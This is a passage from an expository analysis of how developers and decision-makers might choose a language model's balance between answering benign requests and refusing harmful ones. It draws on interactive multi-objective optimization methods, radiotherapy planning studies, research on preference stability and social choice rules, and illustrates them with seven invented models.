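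Another limitation for language models is that the decision-maker has only scores to judge by until the last round. No model in the family scores (71.5, 74), so there are no sample responses to read before then.

### Zionts and Wallenius

Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius proposed one of the earliest interactive methods in 1976. It assumes that the decision-maker's preferences follow a weighted sum of the objectives, and the decision-maker judges trades between objectives instead of setting targets. The algorithm starts with a set of weights, finds the best solution for them and offers trades that lead to neighbouring solutions. Each answer rules out some weights, and the algorithm picks new ones that fit all the answers so far. The search ends when the decision-maker accepts no further trade.

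For the seven models, equal weights on the normalized scores give D as the starting point. The first question is whether to move from D to C, which scores 5 points higher on benign requests and 5 lower on harmful ones. The second is whether to move from D to E, which scores 3 points higher on harmful requests and 8 lower on benign ones. If the decision-maker accepts the first trade and rejects the second, a point on harmful requests is worth less to them than a point on benign requests. Valuing it at 0.5 benign-request points fits both answers and makes C the best model. The next trade, from C to B, gains 3 points on benign requests and loses 10 on harmful ones. If the decision-maker rejects it, the search ends at C.

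Someone who is reluctant to give anything up will reject both of the first two trades and stay at D, even if they would have stayed at C or E had the search started there. Buchanan and Corner tested whether starting points matter in this way in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997). People solved a problem with three objectives using either the Zionts and Wallenius method or a free search, in which they could look wherever they wanted. The starting point affected the results in the Zionts and Wallenius method, but its effect in the free search was not statistically significant.

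Buchanan and Corner suggest that the structure of a method affects how strongly people anchor. This is plausible, because a free search lets people leave the starting region in one step. But a non-significant result does not rule out a moderate effect, so people may still anchor in a free search. A developer can easily check for this by running the search twice, once from B and once from E, to see whether the decision-maker ends up at the same model.

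### Moving along the front in real time

*Navigation* methods let the decision-maker move continuously along the front. In Pareto race, an early example, the decision-maker watches the scores change on a screen while moving. Pareto Navigator, a later method, first approximates the front from a small number of solutions, because calculating each new solution exactly could take too long. The decision-maker sets a direction by naming desired scores, chooses a speed and stops at a point that looks good. The software then searches for the actual solution closest to that point.

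*NAUTILUS Navigator* (Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) starts this movement from a poor point. As decision-makers approach the front, they see the range of reachable scores shrink on every objective. They can change direction, set limits, slow down or go back. The developers consider navigation particularly useful in the learning phase, because seeing scores change together shows people which objectives conflict and how realistic their wishes are.

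People can also indicate a direction by changing an example. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (Song, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the layout of virtual windows around a person wearing a headset. When the person moves a window, the system checks which objectives improved, gives those priority and selects the layout on the front that is closest to the one the person made. In a study with 12 participants, people made fewer manual adjustments than with two other methods, but their overall experience ratings did not differ significantly. With a similar tool for a refusal boundary, a decision-maker might mark refusals that should have been answers, and the tool would then move to a model that makes fewer of them.

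### An experiment with 164 students

In the largest experiment on these methods, at the University of Málaga, 164 economics and business students balanced social, economic and environmental objectives. Each student used only one of E-NAUTILUS, NIMBUS and the reference point method. They answered questions during and after the search, many on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point |
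|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Satisfaction with own performance (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.49 | 4.79 |
| Average time (seconds) | 966 | 844 | 813 |
| Started over at least once | 9.4% | 43.2% | 18% |
| Stopped because they were satisfied | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Some solutions surprised them | 44 | 19 | 36 |
| Result resembled what they had imagined | 26 | 17 | 7 |

NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final solution and the most convinced that it was the best available. E-NAUTILUS users reported the least effort and frustration, and found the process less tiring even though they spent longer on it. This may be partly because E-NAUTILUS sets the number of rounds in advance, so people know when they will finish.

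The reference point method did worst on most questions. Users only have to enter a desired score for each objective, but the students seem to have had trouble deciding which scores to enter. Sixteen of the 56 stopped for reasons other than being satisfied, such as being unable to get the result to change, and only seven said that the result resembled what they had imagined. The simulated investor described earlier got better portfolios after the researchers corrected the targets, but the students had to correct their own, and many apparently found that difficult.

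These results don't show which method led to the best choices, because the researchers left analysis of the students' chosen solutions for later work. A close match with what someone first imagined isn't necessarily good, since the learning phase exists partly to correct unrealistic hopes. NIMBUS users reported the fewest surprises, so some of their confidence may have come from exploring less of the front.

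A method can also raise satisfaction without improving the result. Miettinen and colleagues mention that people may be happier with a solution if the one before it was very bad, and give this as a reason for starting at the nadir point. A safety team might be pleased with a model that declines 88% of harmful requests if it started with one that declined only 60%, but unhappy with the same model if it started with one that declined 96%.

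The researchers recommend E-NAUTILUS for the learning phase and NIMBUS for the decision phase. This fits the ratings, but no group in the experiment used the two in sequence. The students averaged about 19 years old and had no personal stake in the outcome, whereas a team that will have to answer for a deployed model might put up with a more tiring method.

### Inconsistent answers

Computer simulations can test how well a search works when the decision-maker makes mistakes, because the researchers know which solution the simulated decision-maker should prefer. In simulations published in 2015, the decision-maker repeatedly picked the best and worst of six solutions. The problems had two to four objectives, and the preferences followed either a weighted sum or the Chebyshev rule. The algorithm found very good and sometimes nearly optimal solutions in a reasonable number of rounds, even when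 some answers were slightly inconsistent. It made surprisingly little difference whether most of the questions came early or late.

This is reassuring about occasional slips, but real mistakes are often biased in the same direction. If a decision-maker anchors on the starting model, that bias affects every answer, and asking more questions will not cancel the error.

### Soft and hard limits

*Active-MoSH* lets the decision-maker set a soft bound for each objective, which is the score they hope for, and a hard bound, which they will not go below. In each round they see a few solutions and move one bound. The algorithm treats the bounds as imprecise and also learns from the direction of the move. If the decision-maker raises the hard bound on harmful requests, the algorithm infers that they are most interested in solutions near the new limit.

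A second component looks for options that the decision-maker may have missed. It relaxes one hard bound slightly and checks whether another objective could improve. For example, if a team had settled on E because of a 95% limit on harmful requests, relaxing the limit by two points would make D an option and show the team what it was giving up for those two points.

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested the method with 21 online workers, who chose AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. Each worker also used pairwise comparison, full ranking and partial ranking. After two rounds, workers had found better options with bounds than with pairwise comparison or full ranking, but the difference from partial ranking was not quite significant. They trusted the bounds more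 than the other three methods and rated them the most expressive. They also rated the bounds the most demanding, with an average of 3.75 out of 5 for mental effort, compared with 2.75 for pairwise comparison.

The workers had instructions to aim for a particular balance, such as high realism. The study therefore shows that people can use bounds to move towards a known goal, but not that bounds help them discover what they want.

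The behavioural evidence for confidence is weaker than the ratings. Chen and colleagues divide the round in which a good option first appeared by the total number of rounds, and treat a high score as a sign of confidence because it means the person stopped soon afterwards. But finding a good option early does not raise the score. Someone who finds one in round nine and stops at round ten scores 0.9, while someone who finds one in round one and stops at round three scores 0.33. At first, the bounds did not score significantly better than the other methods. They did after people had practised with them four times, but the people using the other methods had not practised in the same way.

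The evidence for the second component is stronger. Workers who had it scored 0.80 on the same measure, compared with 0.62 for workers who used the bounds without it. Reassuring people that nothing better lies just outside the bounds seems to help them stop searching.

Chen and colleagues also gave the method to one expert, who planned internal radiation treatment for three past cervical cancer patients. The plans had to balance the dose to the tumour against doses to five healthy regions, and the expert had 30 minutes for each. Each plan's score was an average of the six objectives relative to the plan doctors had approved. The expert scored 1.11 with bounds and about 0.8 with the other methods. In one case, the new plan covered slightly more of the tumour than the approved plan, 96.0% against 95.6%, and gave the bladder a lower dose. The average gives all six objectives equal weight, which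 a doctor might not do.

### Doctors choosing radiotherapy plans

External radiotherapy offers the closest thing to field evidence. Planners must give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. Some hospitals use software that calculates a set of plans on the Pareto front and provides a slider for each objective. Moving a slider blends the stored plans and immediately updates the displayed dose.

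Specialist planners usually do this work, and a doctor approves the result. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which doctors moved the sliders themselves for 22 past patients, 12 with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. The brain cases had about 15 sliders and took 16 minutes on average, while the prostate cases had about 9 and took 10 minutes. With practice, the time for a prostate case fell from 13 minutes to 7.

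The doctors seemed to enjoy the control. One said during a session, "that was a good deal". Two weeks later, each doctor compared their own plan with the one the patient had received, without knowing which was which.

| Cases | Preferred the doctor's plan | Preferred the planner's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, judged by the doctor who navigated | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate cancer, judged by the doctor who navigated | 2 | 6 | 2 |
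| Prostate cancer, judged by a second doctor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The doctors who navigated preferred the planner's work in 12 cases and their own in 5. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in seven, so this does not show that navigating made the plans worse. But it gives no sign that doing the search themselves leads people to a result they prefer. The doctors had very little training with the sliders, while the planners were experienced, knew the doctors' tastes and had used similar software.

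The second doctor leaned the other way on the same ten prostate cases. Both doctors considered all the plans acceptable, and most of their preferences were slight. As with the choice between C and D, reasonable people can disagree about the options that remain once a search has removed the clearly worse ones. In one brain case, the doctor would have preferred a plan halfway between the two offered.

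In another study, nine radiation oncologists and ten medical physicists disagreed more systematically when they rated pairs of plans for five prostate cancer patients. The plans differed in how much of the target area received too little radiation and how well they spared the rectum. The oncologists preferred plans with 2.5 to 4% under-dosage, which spared the rectum more, while the physicists preferred 1 to 2.5%. When the same people also saw the Pareto front, they consistently chose plans with only 0.5 to 1%.

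That shift was at least as large as the difference between the professions. The experts may have learned from the front that they could get better coverage while giving up little, or the bend in the curve may have drawn their attention regardless of the consequences for patients. The result doesn't show which choice was better, but it shows that an analyst can change the outcome by deciding whether to display the front. It is also relevant to knee points, because the experts who saw a front all moved to the same part of it, which the researchers call the trade-off region.

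*Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer* reports a more favourable result. Two oncologists, who did not know which plan was which, rated all nine plans made with multi-objective software above the plans that doctors had approved. But the approved plans came from a different planning system, so the improvement may be due more to better software than to better choices along a front.

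*Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* describes a use of navigation closer to choosing one language model for many users. Two hospitals each explored the tradeoffs on 10 past patients, fixed a setting for an automatic planner and applied it to 20 others. Reviewers at the other hospital then compared the automatic plans with the original ones without knowing which was which. A developer could similarly have the decision-maker choose a model using one set of conversations, then have someone else judge it on conversations not used in the choice.

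### Using these methods for language models

Several interactive methods save computing by generating only the solutions the decision-maker asks for, which matters when each solution takes hours to simulate. A tradeoff family is already trained, and changing a setting takes almost no time, so a developer can test many members in advance and let the decision-maker explore them without waiting. E-NAUTILUS and NAUTILUS Navigator suit this situation because they work from a stored set of solutions.

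Testing is the slower part. In radiotherapy, blending two plans equally gives roughly the average of their doses, so the sliders can show a good estimate immediately. With language models, an equal blend of the parameters of C and D may not answer 90.5% of benign requests, the average of the two models' rates, and its responses might differ from those of both models in ways that neither score captures. The sliders should therefore stop only at tested settings or mark the scores between them as estimates. After the decision-maker chooses a setting, the developer should test it again on new prompts.

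With two objectives, a chart of the front and a few questions about neighbouring models are enough. Interactive methods become more useful when a developer scores a model separately on, say, fraud, weapons, medical advice, tone and several languages. NIMBUS then has an advantage over the reference point method because it returns at most four solutions in each round, while the reference point method returns one more than the number of objectives.

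The decision-maker should also see sample responses throughout the search, so methods that move between real models are a better fit. An analyst could use E-NAUTILUS for a first look at the numbers, then switch to NIMBUS and show responses from each model it returns. At the end, the decision-maker could compare the chosen model with its neighbours under neutral labels, as the radiotherapy doctors did. If they prefer a neighbour, the search probably stopped too early, or the difference is too small for them to notice.

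## Whether stated tradeoffs stay the same over time and across methods

A decision-maker who chooses one model today might choose another next month, or might have chosen another today if the analyst had used a different method. Most experiments on these methods question people in a single session, so they can't rule this out. To find out, researchers have to measure *test-retest stability*, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question later.

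Suppose a safety lead says in March that one point of harmful requests declined is worth two points of benign requests answered, which selects D from the seven invented models. In April they say it is worth three, which selects E. Their view may not have changed, and they may have expressed it imprecisely. They may have learned from the first session what they wanted all along. They may have changed their mind for a good reason, such as news of a fraud committed with the company's model. Or they may never have had an exchange rate, and worked one out each time from whatever the questions brought to mind.

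Each explanation predicts a different pattern in later answers and calls for a different response.

| Reason for the change | What later answers should look like | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | They scatter around the same average, mostly on close calls | Ask several times and average |
| Learning | They settle down with practice | Rely on the later answers |
| A real change of mind | They move after some event and stay there | Use the new answer and reconsider the model |
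| Preferences built during questioning | They depend on the wording, order and method | Ask in several ways and report the range |

Two sessions can't distinguish these cases, because a single change from 2 to 3 fits all of them. A third session helps, as does asking the person what happened between sessions.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

Economists usually assume that people already have preferences and that a good question can uncover them. In 1996, the economist Charles Plott defended a version of this view called the *discovered preference hypothesis*. As Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh explain in *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, Plott thought that people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first, and that their answers become less random as they learn how the task works and what they want. This requires repetition, feedback on the consequences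 of their choices, and a belief that those consequences are real.

Psychologists including Paul Slovic, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one, especially on an unfamiliar subject. People may focus on whichever objective the question makes prominent, or anchor on the first number they see. A preference built this way may apply only to one type of question, and they may soon forget it.

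If Plott is right, answers should become more consistent with each repetition, and different methods should produce increasingly similar results. If people construct their preferences, repetition alone may not make their answers more consistent, especially when they have had time to forget their earlier ones. Question order and method should also continue to affect the answers.

Both views can be true of the same person. Like the participants in Ali and colleagues' cancer study, a safety team may be certain which error is worse without knowing by how much. It may have no settled view on whether helping someone make a weapon is 50 or 5,000 times worse than refusing to answer a homework question.

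Plott's conditions are also hard to meet when choosing a refusal boundary. A survey gives respondents no feedback, and after release a developer hears much more about needless refusals than about harmful answers.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

In the most intensive retest, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details so that participants would be less likely to notice the repeats.

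The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82, but the researchers analysed only those who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. They defined stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's most common answer to the same pair.

In the second study, average stability was 99.0% or higher for the three uncontroversial pairs. It was between 85.8% and 87.9% for the three controversial pairs, on which participants disagreed. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants split 53 to 47 between them. Boerstler and colleagues summarize instability on controversial pairs as around 10 to 18%, although the averages for individual pairs in the two studies range only from 10 to 14%.

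The lower figures are the relevant ones for a tradeoff family. In two of the three uncontroversial pairs, one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every listed detail, so people only had to recognise that one option dominated. No model on a Pareto front dominates another, so comparing them is more like judging the controversial pairs.

A stability of 86% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the measure can't fall below 50%. Each pair in the second study appeared up to 20 times, and someone answering by coin toss would score about 59% on average. Given how much participants varied, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same pair would agree about 80% of the time.

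Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice and went back to alter it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for the pair described above. The best predictor of a change was how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues used all of each person's answers to estimate how much that person valued each detail, and scored every patient accordingly. The closer the two patients' scores, the less stable the person's answer (the score gap and stability had a correlation of 0.43 on controversial pairs).

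This is consistent with random error, and also with people being indifferent and picking either patient. Both make an exchange rate harder to measure. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to close calls are the most useful for locating a person's boundary, but are also the most likely to change.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person made matching predictions 79.6% of the time. Perfectly consistent simulated answers scored only 88.6%, because 60 answers are too few to fit such a model exactly, so real inconsistency accounts for about nine points of the shortfall. Models of different people matched 73.4% of the time, and the researchers found it surprising that people agreed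 with themselves only slightly more than with others. But for the comparison between people, they fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, which makes the models more precise and raises agreement. Using the same amount of data per model in both comparisons would probably show a larger gap.

Participants had nothing at stake, and both samples were small and mostly American. Doctors or patients might be more consistent, or less.

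### Choices repeated after months and years

Environmental economists have studied stated tradeoffs over longer intervals using *choice experiments*, surveys in which people choose among options that differ in several respects, usually including cost. Researchers use these choices to calculate willingness to pay, the rate at which people would trade money for some improvement.

*Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment* (Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet, 2016) reports a survey of 1,000 people in Switzerland about removing traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from wastewater. Each person made six choices, each between two policies and no change. The researchers sent the same questions again after 6 and 24 months. About 300 people answered the first repeat, 245 answered the second, and 131 answered both.

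Those 131 made the same choice 63% of the time after six months and 59% after two years. Random choices in the same overall proportions would have matched about 40% of the time. In the original survey, 250 people saw their first question again a few questions later, and only 80% gave the same answer. So about half of the changes found after two years could be error or indecision that was already present within minutes.

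Many of the changes cancelled out across the group, and in most comparisons the overall pattern of preferences did not differ significantly between surveys. Average willingness to pay was less steady. Among the 131 people who answered all three surveys, it fell from 103 francs a year to 77 after six months, then rose to 87. Among all 304 who answered the first repeat, it rose from 106 to 141. Because the direction of the change depends on which returning respondents the researchers include, it probably does not reflect a general shift in what people want.

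Matthews and colleagues tested Plott's prediction more directly by surveying people three times at equal intervals. New Zealand residents ranked six beach management options that differed in erosion protection, building on the headland and annual taxes. Of the 1,059 people who took the first survey, 387 completed all three over six months.

Respondents gave 29% of the options the same rank in the second survey as in the first, compared with 17% expected from random ranking. If they had been discovering their preferences, their rankings should have matched more often between the second and third surveys, but the share fell slightly to 28%. They also continued to favour options placed further to the left on the screen. Average willingness to pay for restoring the dunes was $88 a year in the first survey, $32 in the second and $61 in the third, with wide margins of error. People liked dune restoration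 and disliked building on the headland in every survey, so the direction of their preferences was much more stable than the dollar amounts.

Matthews and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the dispute. Respondents never saw the consequences of their choices, so Plott could reply that they had no chance to learn. But the finding is evidence that asking the same survey question three times won't produce a firm exchange rate.

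People can also have good reasons to change their minds. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026), a preprint on choices between COVID-19 vaccines, compares three waves of surveys in nine countries. It reports that preferences were highly consistent overall, but that the importance of individual vaccine features changed in ways that differed by country.

Tran, Maris and Hess (2025), in *Temporal stability of preferences*, studied vaccine choices in Australia and New Zealand during 2020 and 2021. They sorted people into three groups: those who mainly wanted a vaccine quickly, those who were sensitive to price and those who were hesitant. The probability of staying in the same group through all three waves was 0.62 in Australia and 0.61 in New Zealand, compared with about 0.2 if people had been sorted randomly in the same proportions. The groups were therefore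 fairly stable, but nearly four in ten people moved, and moves were linked to changes in their social and economic circumstances and in government pandemic policy. Similarly, a developer who learns that criminals have started using its model should value refusals more highly than before, and an analyst would be wrong to treat the new answer as an error.

### Two methods with the same people

Changing the method can alter answers as much as the passage of time does. In their third survey, Brouwer and colleagues asked respondents directly for the most they would pay for the cleaner water. The average was 95 francs among those asked after the choice questions and 157 among those asked before them. That difference is larger than any change over two years in answers to the direct question. Answers given after the choices also tended to follow the price of the last option the person had chosen,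 as one would expect if people were constructing an amount from the numbers they had just seen.

Brouwer and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that answers to the direct question were stable over time while values calculated from choices were not. Over two years, the averages fell by 18% for the direct question and 15% for the choices. Only the 15% fall was statistically significant, but it was measured in 131 people and the 18% fall in 69.

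The closest comparison to choosing an operating point is *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies* (Zheng and Lienert, 2018). The researchers interviewed the same ten people twice about a Swiss wastewater decision with six options. In the first interviews, they elicited weights with a variant of swing weighting and value functions with midvalue splitting. In the second, people compared pairs of imaginary options, and the researchers calculated which weights and value functions on 19 objectives would fit the answers.

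Both methods led to similar best options. Individual preferences were sometimes rather different, which Zheng and Lienert say the constructed view can largely explain. The interviews differed in date as well as method, so other explanations are possible. With 19 objectives, many different sets of weights may also fit the same comparisons, so a person could give two very different sets without contradicting themselves. Agreement on the best options is more useful to a decision-maker than agreement on the weights, but ten people are too few to show how often the best options would agree. In Zintgraf and colleagues' trial in Amsterdam, at least one of the two traffic experts ended up with a different option when the method changed.

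### When a change alters the chosen model

Weights can change substantially without affecting the decision. Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, repeated weight elicitation with several groups involved in a Swiss wastewater decision. They used swing weighting and a variant that combines it with SMART, and compared the results with earlier interviews. The two methods gave significantly different weights, and weights changed over time under both methods. They changed less with swing weighting, which people found slightly harder.

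The recommendation was steadier, with an unconventional decentralised system ranking first or second out of six options in 92% of all the surveys and interviews. The top choice could still have changed many times, but a planner could safely have kept this system on a shortlist of two. In every procedure, people also gave more weight to protecting the environment and having a system that works well than to cutting costs.

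Among the invented models, a stated weight can change without changing the choice. D is best at any exchange rate between 1 and 2.67, which on normalized scores means a weight on harmful requests of about 0.45 to 0.68. A decision-maker could say 0.50 in one session and 0.65 in the next and get D both times. A much smaller change, from 0.67 to 0.70, would switch the choice to E. An analyst should therefore calculate which model each session's weight selects before comparing the weights themselves.

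Suppose a person's stated exchange rate typically varies by a factor of 1.5 between sessions (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If the answers centre on 1.6, near the middle of D's band, D wins in about 77% of sessions. If they centre on 1.1, D wins in 58% and C in 41%.

The second person changes models more often, but a wrong choice matters less for them. At a rate of 1.1, D is better than C by the equivalent of only half a percentage point of benign requests answered. A wrong choice matters more for someone whose rate swings between 0.5 and 4. They would pick C one day and E the next, and at a rate of 4, C is worse than E by the equivalent of 19 points.

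A choice that hardly matters to the decision-maker can still matter to other people. Boerstler and colleagues observe that someone may be indifferent about which of two patients receives a kidney, even though the outcome matters to the patients. Replacing C with D likewise changes which requests the model refuses. A decision-maker who can't choose between them should look for another reason to prefer one, such as new evidence about how severe the harmful answers are, rather than choose based on their mood that day.

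None of these studies asked people to choose between language models, so their figures give only a rough idea of how far an exchange rate might move. Willingness to pay fell by 25% among Brouwer and colleagues' 131 respondents. The same percentage fall would lower an exchange rate of 1.6 to 1.2, and D would still be the model chosen. The value of dune restoration fell from $88 to $32 between Matthews and colleagues' first two surveys. That percentage fall would lower the rate from 1.6 to about 0.6, and C would be chosen instead. Both falls are changes in group averages, and one person's answers could move further.

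### Practice, checks and repeated sessions

The simplest remedy is to repeat the questions on different days, which works well for people who have a view but sometimes misstate it. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. For someone who gives their usual answer only 60% of the time, the majority will match it only about 65% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues had participants of both kinds, so an analyst should look at each person's record before treating an average as meaningful.

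Practice within a session may reduce errors. Brouwer and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and others in which people were inconsistent in 15% of choices at the start and about half as often after 30 repetitions. But people may become more consistent only because they have settled on a rule for answering the survey. In a study by Matthews and colleagues, respondents did not become more consistent over surveys three months apart.

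Consistency checks prompt people to notice and resolve their own contradictions. Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tested them with 769 people in Switzerland who weighted ten objectives for a wastewater system. In half of the survey versions, people gave weights once, by swing weighting. In the others, they also answered tradeoff questions, saw both sets of weights and could revise them. Half of the versions of each kind were also embedded in a game.

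The checks raised scores on a 10-point test of facts about the objectives by only about 0.4 points. People who went through them reported more mental effort and, if anything, slightly less confidence in their stated preferences (3.14 against 3.29 out of 5). In the version without the game, 51% of people who started the survey with the checks finished it, compared with 65% of those who started it without them.

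With the checks, 34 people gave almost equal weight to all ten objectives, compared with two people without them. Some may have done this because it was the easiest way to make their two sets of weights agree. If so, their answers were consistent but don't show what they want. Aubert and colleagues did not question people again later, so they could not tell whether the checks made preferences more stable. Lower confidence may even be a benefit if people had been too sure of their first answers.

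Oliveira and Dias, in *The potential learning effect of a MCDA approach on consumer preferences*, interviewed 219 people in Portugal about buying a car. Participants first ranked three vehicles in each of nine questions. They then spent another session on midvalue splitting and tradeoff questions, and later answered the original nine again. Only 8% gave the same answers to all nine, and 15% ended up with the same ranking of six real vehicle types.

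The 8% figure doesn't mean that most individual rankings changed. If everyone gave the same answer again on each ranking 75% of the time, about 8% would match on all nine. The most frequent reversal was between the diesel car and the hybrid, which cost the same and differed little in range, fuel costs and emissions, so choices between similar options were again the least stable.

Oliveira and Dias suggest that the exercise helped people learn what they wanted. For 25% of those whose ranking changed, every change moved toward the ranking the exercise produced, but for 23% every change moved away from it. No control group repeated the nine questions without the exercise. The results therefore give little reason to think that a full analysis makes later choices more stable.

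Asking people how sure they are takes less effort and has better support. Brouwer and colleagues' respondents were more likely to stick with choices they felt certain about. Matthews and colleagues found no significant change in average preferences among the 180 people who said they would definitely or probably make the same choice in real life, although a change is harder to detect in a smaller group. They also cite a study that found no significant link between certainty and consistency, so confident answers are also worth checking when the stakes are high.

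A developer could combine these remedies with little extra work, because the models are already trained and only the questions need repeating. The analyst might use swing weighting in the first session and comparisons between models a week or two later, without reminding the decision-maker of the earlier result. If both sessions lead to D, differences in the weights don't affect the choice. If one leads to D and the other to E, a third session can compare just those two models, showing their error counts and sample responses under neutral labels. A decision-maker who still switches between them has no stable preference, and the developer should record that instead of reporting a precise exchange rate.

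## Making one choice for many people

A company that deploys one model is usually choosing for millions of users who would pick different points on the front. Harmful answers can also hurt people who never use the model. The company therefore needs a rule for combining the preferences of everyone affected, and different rules can select different models from the same preferences.

### How much people disagree

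In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States about automated systems for medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. Each person saw one scenario and answered questions about four of the study's eight tradeoffs. Every question offered four bundles. For the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, they ranged from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is highly inaccurate.

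Between 68% (hiring) and 80% (prison sentencing) of participants chose one of the two more accurate bundles, so a fifth to a third disagreed with the majority. The bundles contained no numbers, so nobody can calculate an exchange rate from the answers. The wording probably affected the answers. Some participants accepted the bias because favouring a small group seemed to do little harm to everyone else, and they might have answered differently about a system biased against a racial minority.

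Answers differed significantly between scenarios for only two of the eight tradeoffs, although Bosri and colleagues describe preferences as highly dependent on context. Both tradeoffs set fairness against the privacy of the people whose records trained the system. In the hiring scenario, for example, 76% put fairness ahead of hiding whose records had been used, compared with 40% in the mortgage scenario. The scenarios also differed in what the records revealed, a criminal background in one and membership of a minority in the other, which may explain the gap. Only about 100 people answered each question in each scenario, so the study could have missed moderate differences in the other six tradeoffs. Each person saw only one scenario, so the differences are between groups and don't show whether an individual's preferences would change with the scenario.

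People can also disagree about what an objective means. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) showed 43 undergraduates 50 pairs of criminal defendants each and asked whether a program that predicts reoffending should treat the two defendants in each pair equally. The researchers used each student's answers as a definition of fairness, trained the program to follow that definition more or less strictly, and plotted a tradeoff curve for each student.

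The curves varied widely between students. Some students' definitions allowed large gains in fairness for a slight loss of accuracy, while others required a proportional loss of accuracy for every gain. The number of pairs a student marked explained only part of this variation. Among students who marked about 16 pairs, the program's error rate still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. When Jung and colleagues combined all 1,432 demands, they estimated that about a quarter accounted for all the difficulty.

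The seven invented models have one front because everyone accepts the same scores. If people disagree about which requests are harmful, they will score the same model differently, and no way of combining weights will resolve that disagreement. A developer should therefore have people label a sample of requests before asking them about tradeoffs. If most of the disagreement concerns a few kinds of request, as Jung and colleagues' result suggests it might, the developer can decide those separately.

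### Negotiation

Discussion sometimes produces an agreement that a survey would not. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, asked 18 people with no background in AI how to measure the fairness of a credit-rating model. They first explained eight measures to each person separately. Seven people, the largest group, most preferred to compare approval rates between groups whose members are alike in relevant ways, such as employment. Others preferred to check whether a decision would change if the same applicant had a different age or gender. Their answers for the largest acceptable gap between groups ranged from zero to 30%.

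The participants then met in three teams to agree on a measure. The first team voted by majority until it split three against three, then agreed to use one measure first and keep the other for complaints. The second team required unanimous decisions, and nobody changed their mind, so it also combined measures. The third team held a debate, which a few people dominated, and chose a similar combination in the opposite order.

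All three teams reached agreement by keeping more than one measure. A developer who can deploy only one model can't do that, although people who want C and people who want E might settle on D. The third team also shows that the outcome can depend on who argues best. Voting before the discussion would at least show how far the final agreement moved from what people first wanted.

### Votes on safety and votes on style

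The wording of a refusal is another complication, because it affects how people judge the decision to refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot responses each. Participants played someone with either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. The responses ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer, and included what the researchers call partial compliance, which gave general information without usable details.

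Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction. Response style also predicted what participants thought was ethically appropriate for the model to do, even after the researchers accounted for the reason behind the request. If E refuses curtly and C refuses politely, people voting between them are therefore partly voting on politeness. Developers should give both models the same style before asking people to choose, and may find that better wording removes some of the disagreement.

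User ratings are also a poor measure of safety. Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with malicious intentions. With partial compliance, the model is deliberately vague and never tells the user that it is holding something back. A developer could reasonably reject partial compliance for that reason, however well it scores, as Anthropic rejected invisible safeguards.

### Three groups and seven models

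Suppose people agree on the scores and have seen every model in the same style. Asked to choose among the seven invented models, 40% of people prefer B, 25% prefer C and 35% prefer E. Each group judges models by a weighted sum of the raw scores. The table shows these sums rescaled so that each group's favourite of the seven models is worth 1 and its least favourite is worth 0.

| Group | Share | Weight on harmful requests | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D | Value of E |
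|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's supporters | 40% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| C's supporters | 25% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| E's supporters | 35% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The rules described below select three different models, and each makes its own assumption about how to compare people.

| Rule | Model chosen | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | B | Only favourites matter |
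| Pairwise votes, or the median | C | Votes count equally, however strongly people feel |
| Average weight | C | A one-point gain on both scores is worth the same to everyone |
| Average exchange rate | D | One point of benign requests answered is worth the same to everyone |
| Worst-off group | D | One group's level of satisfaction is comparable with another's |
| Nash bargaining | C or D | Gains need no common unit, but everyone starts from the same fallback |

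### Votes and the median

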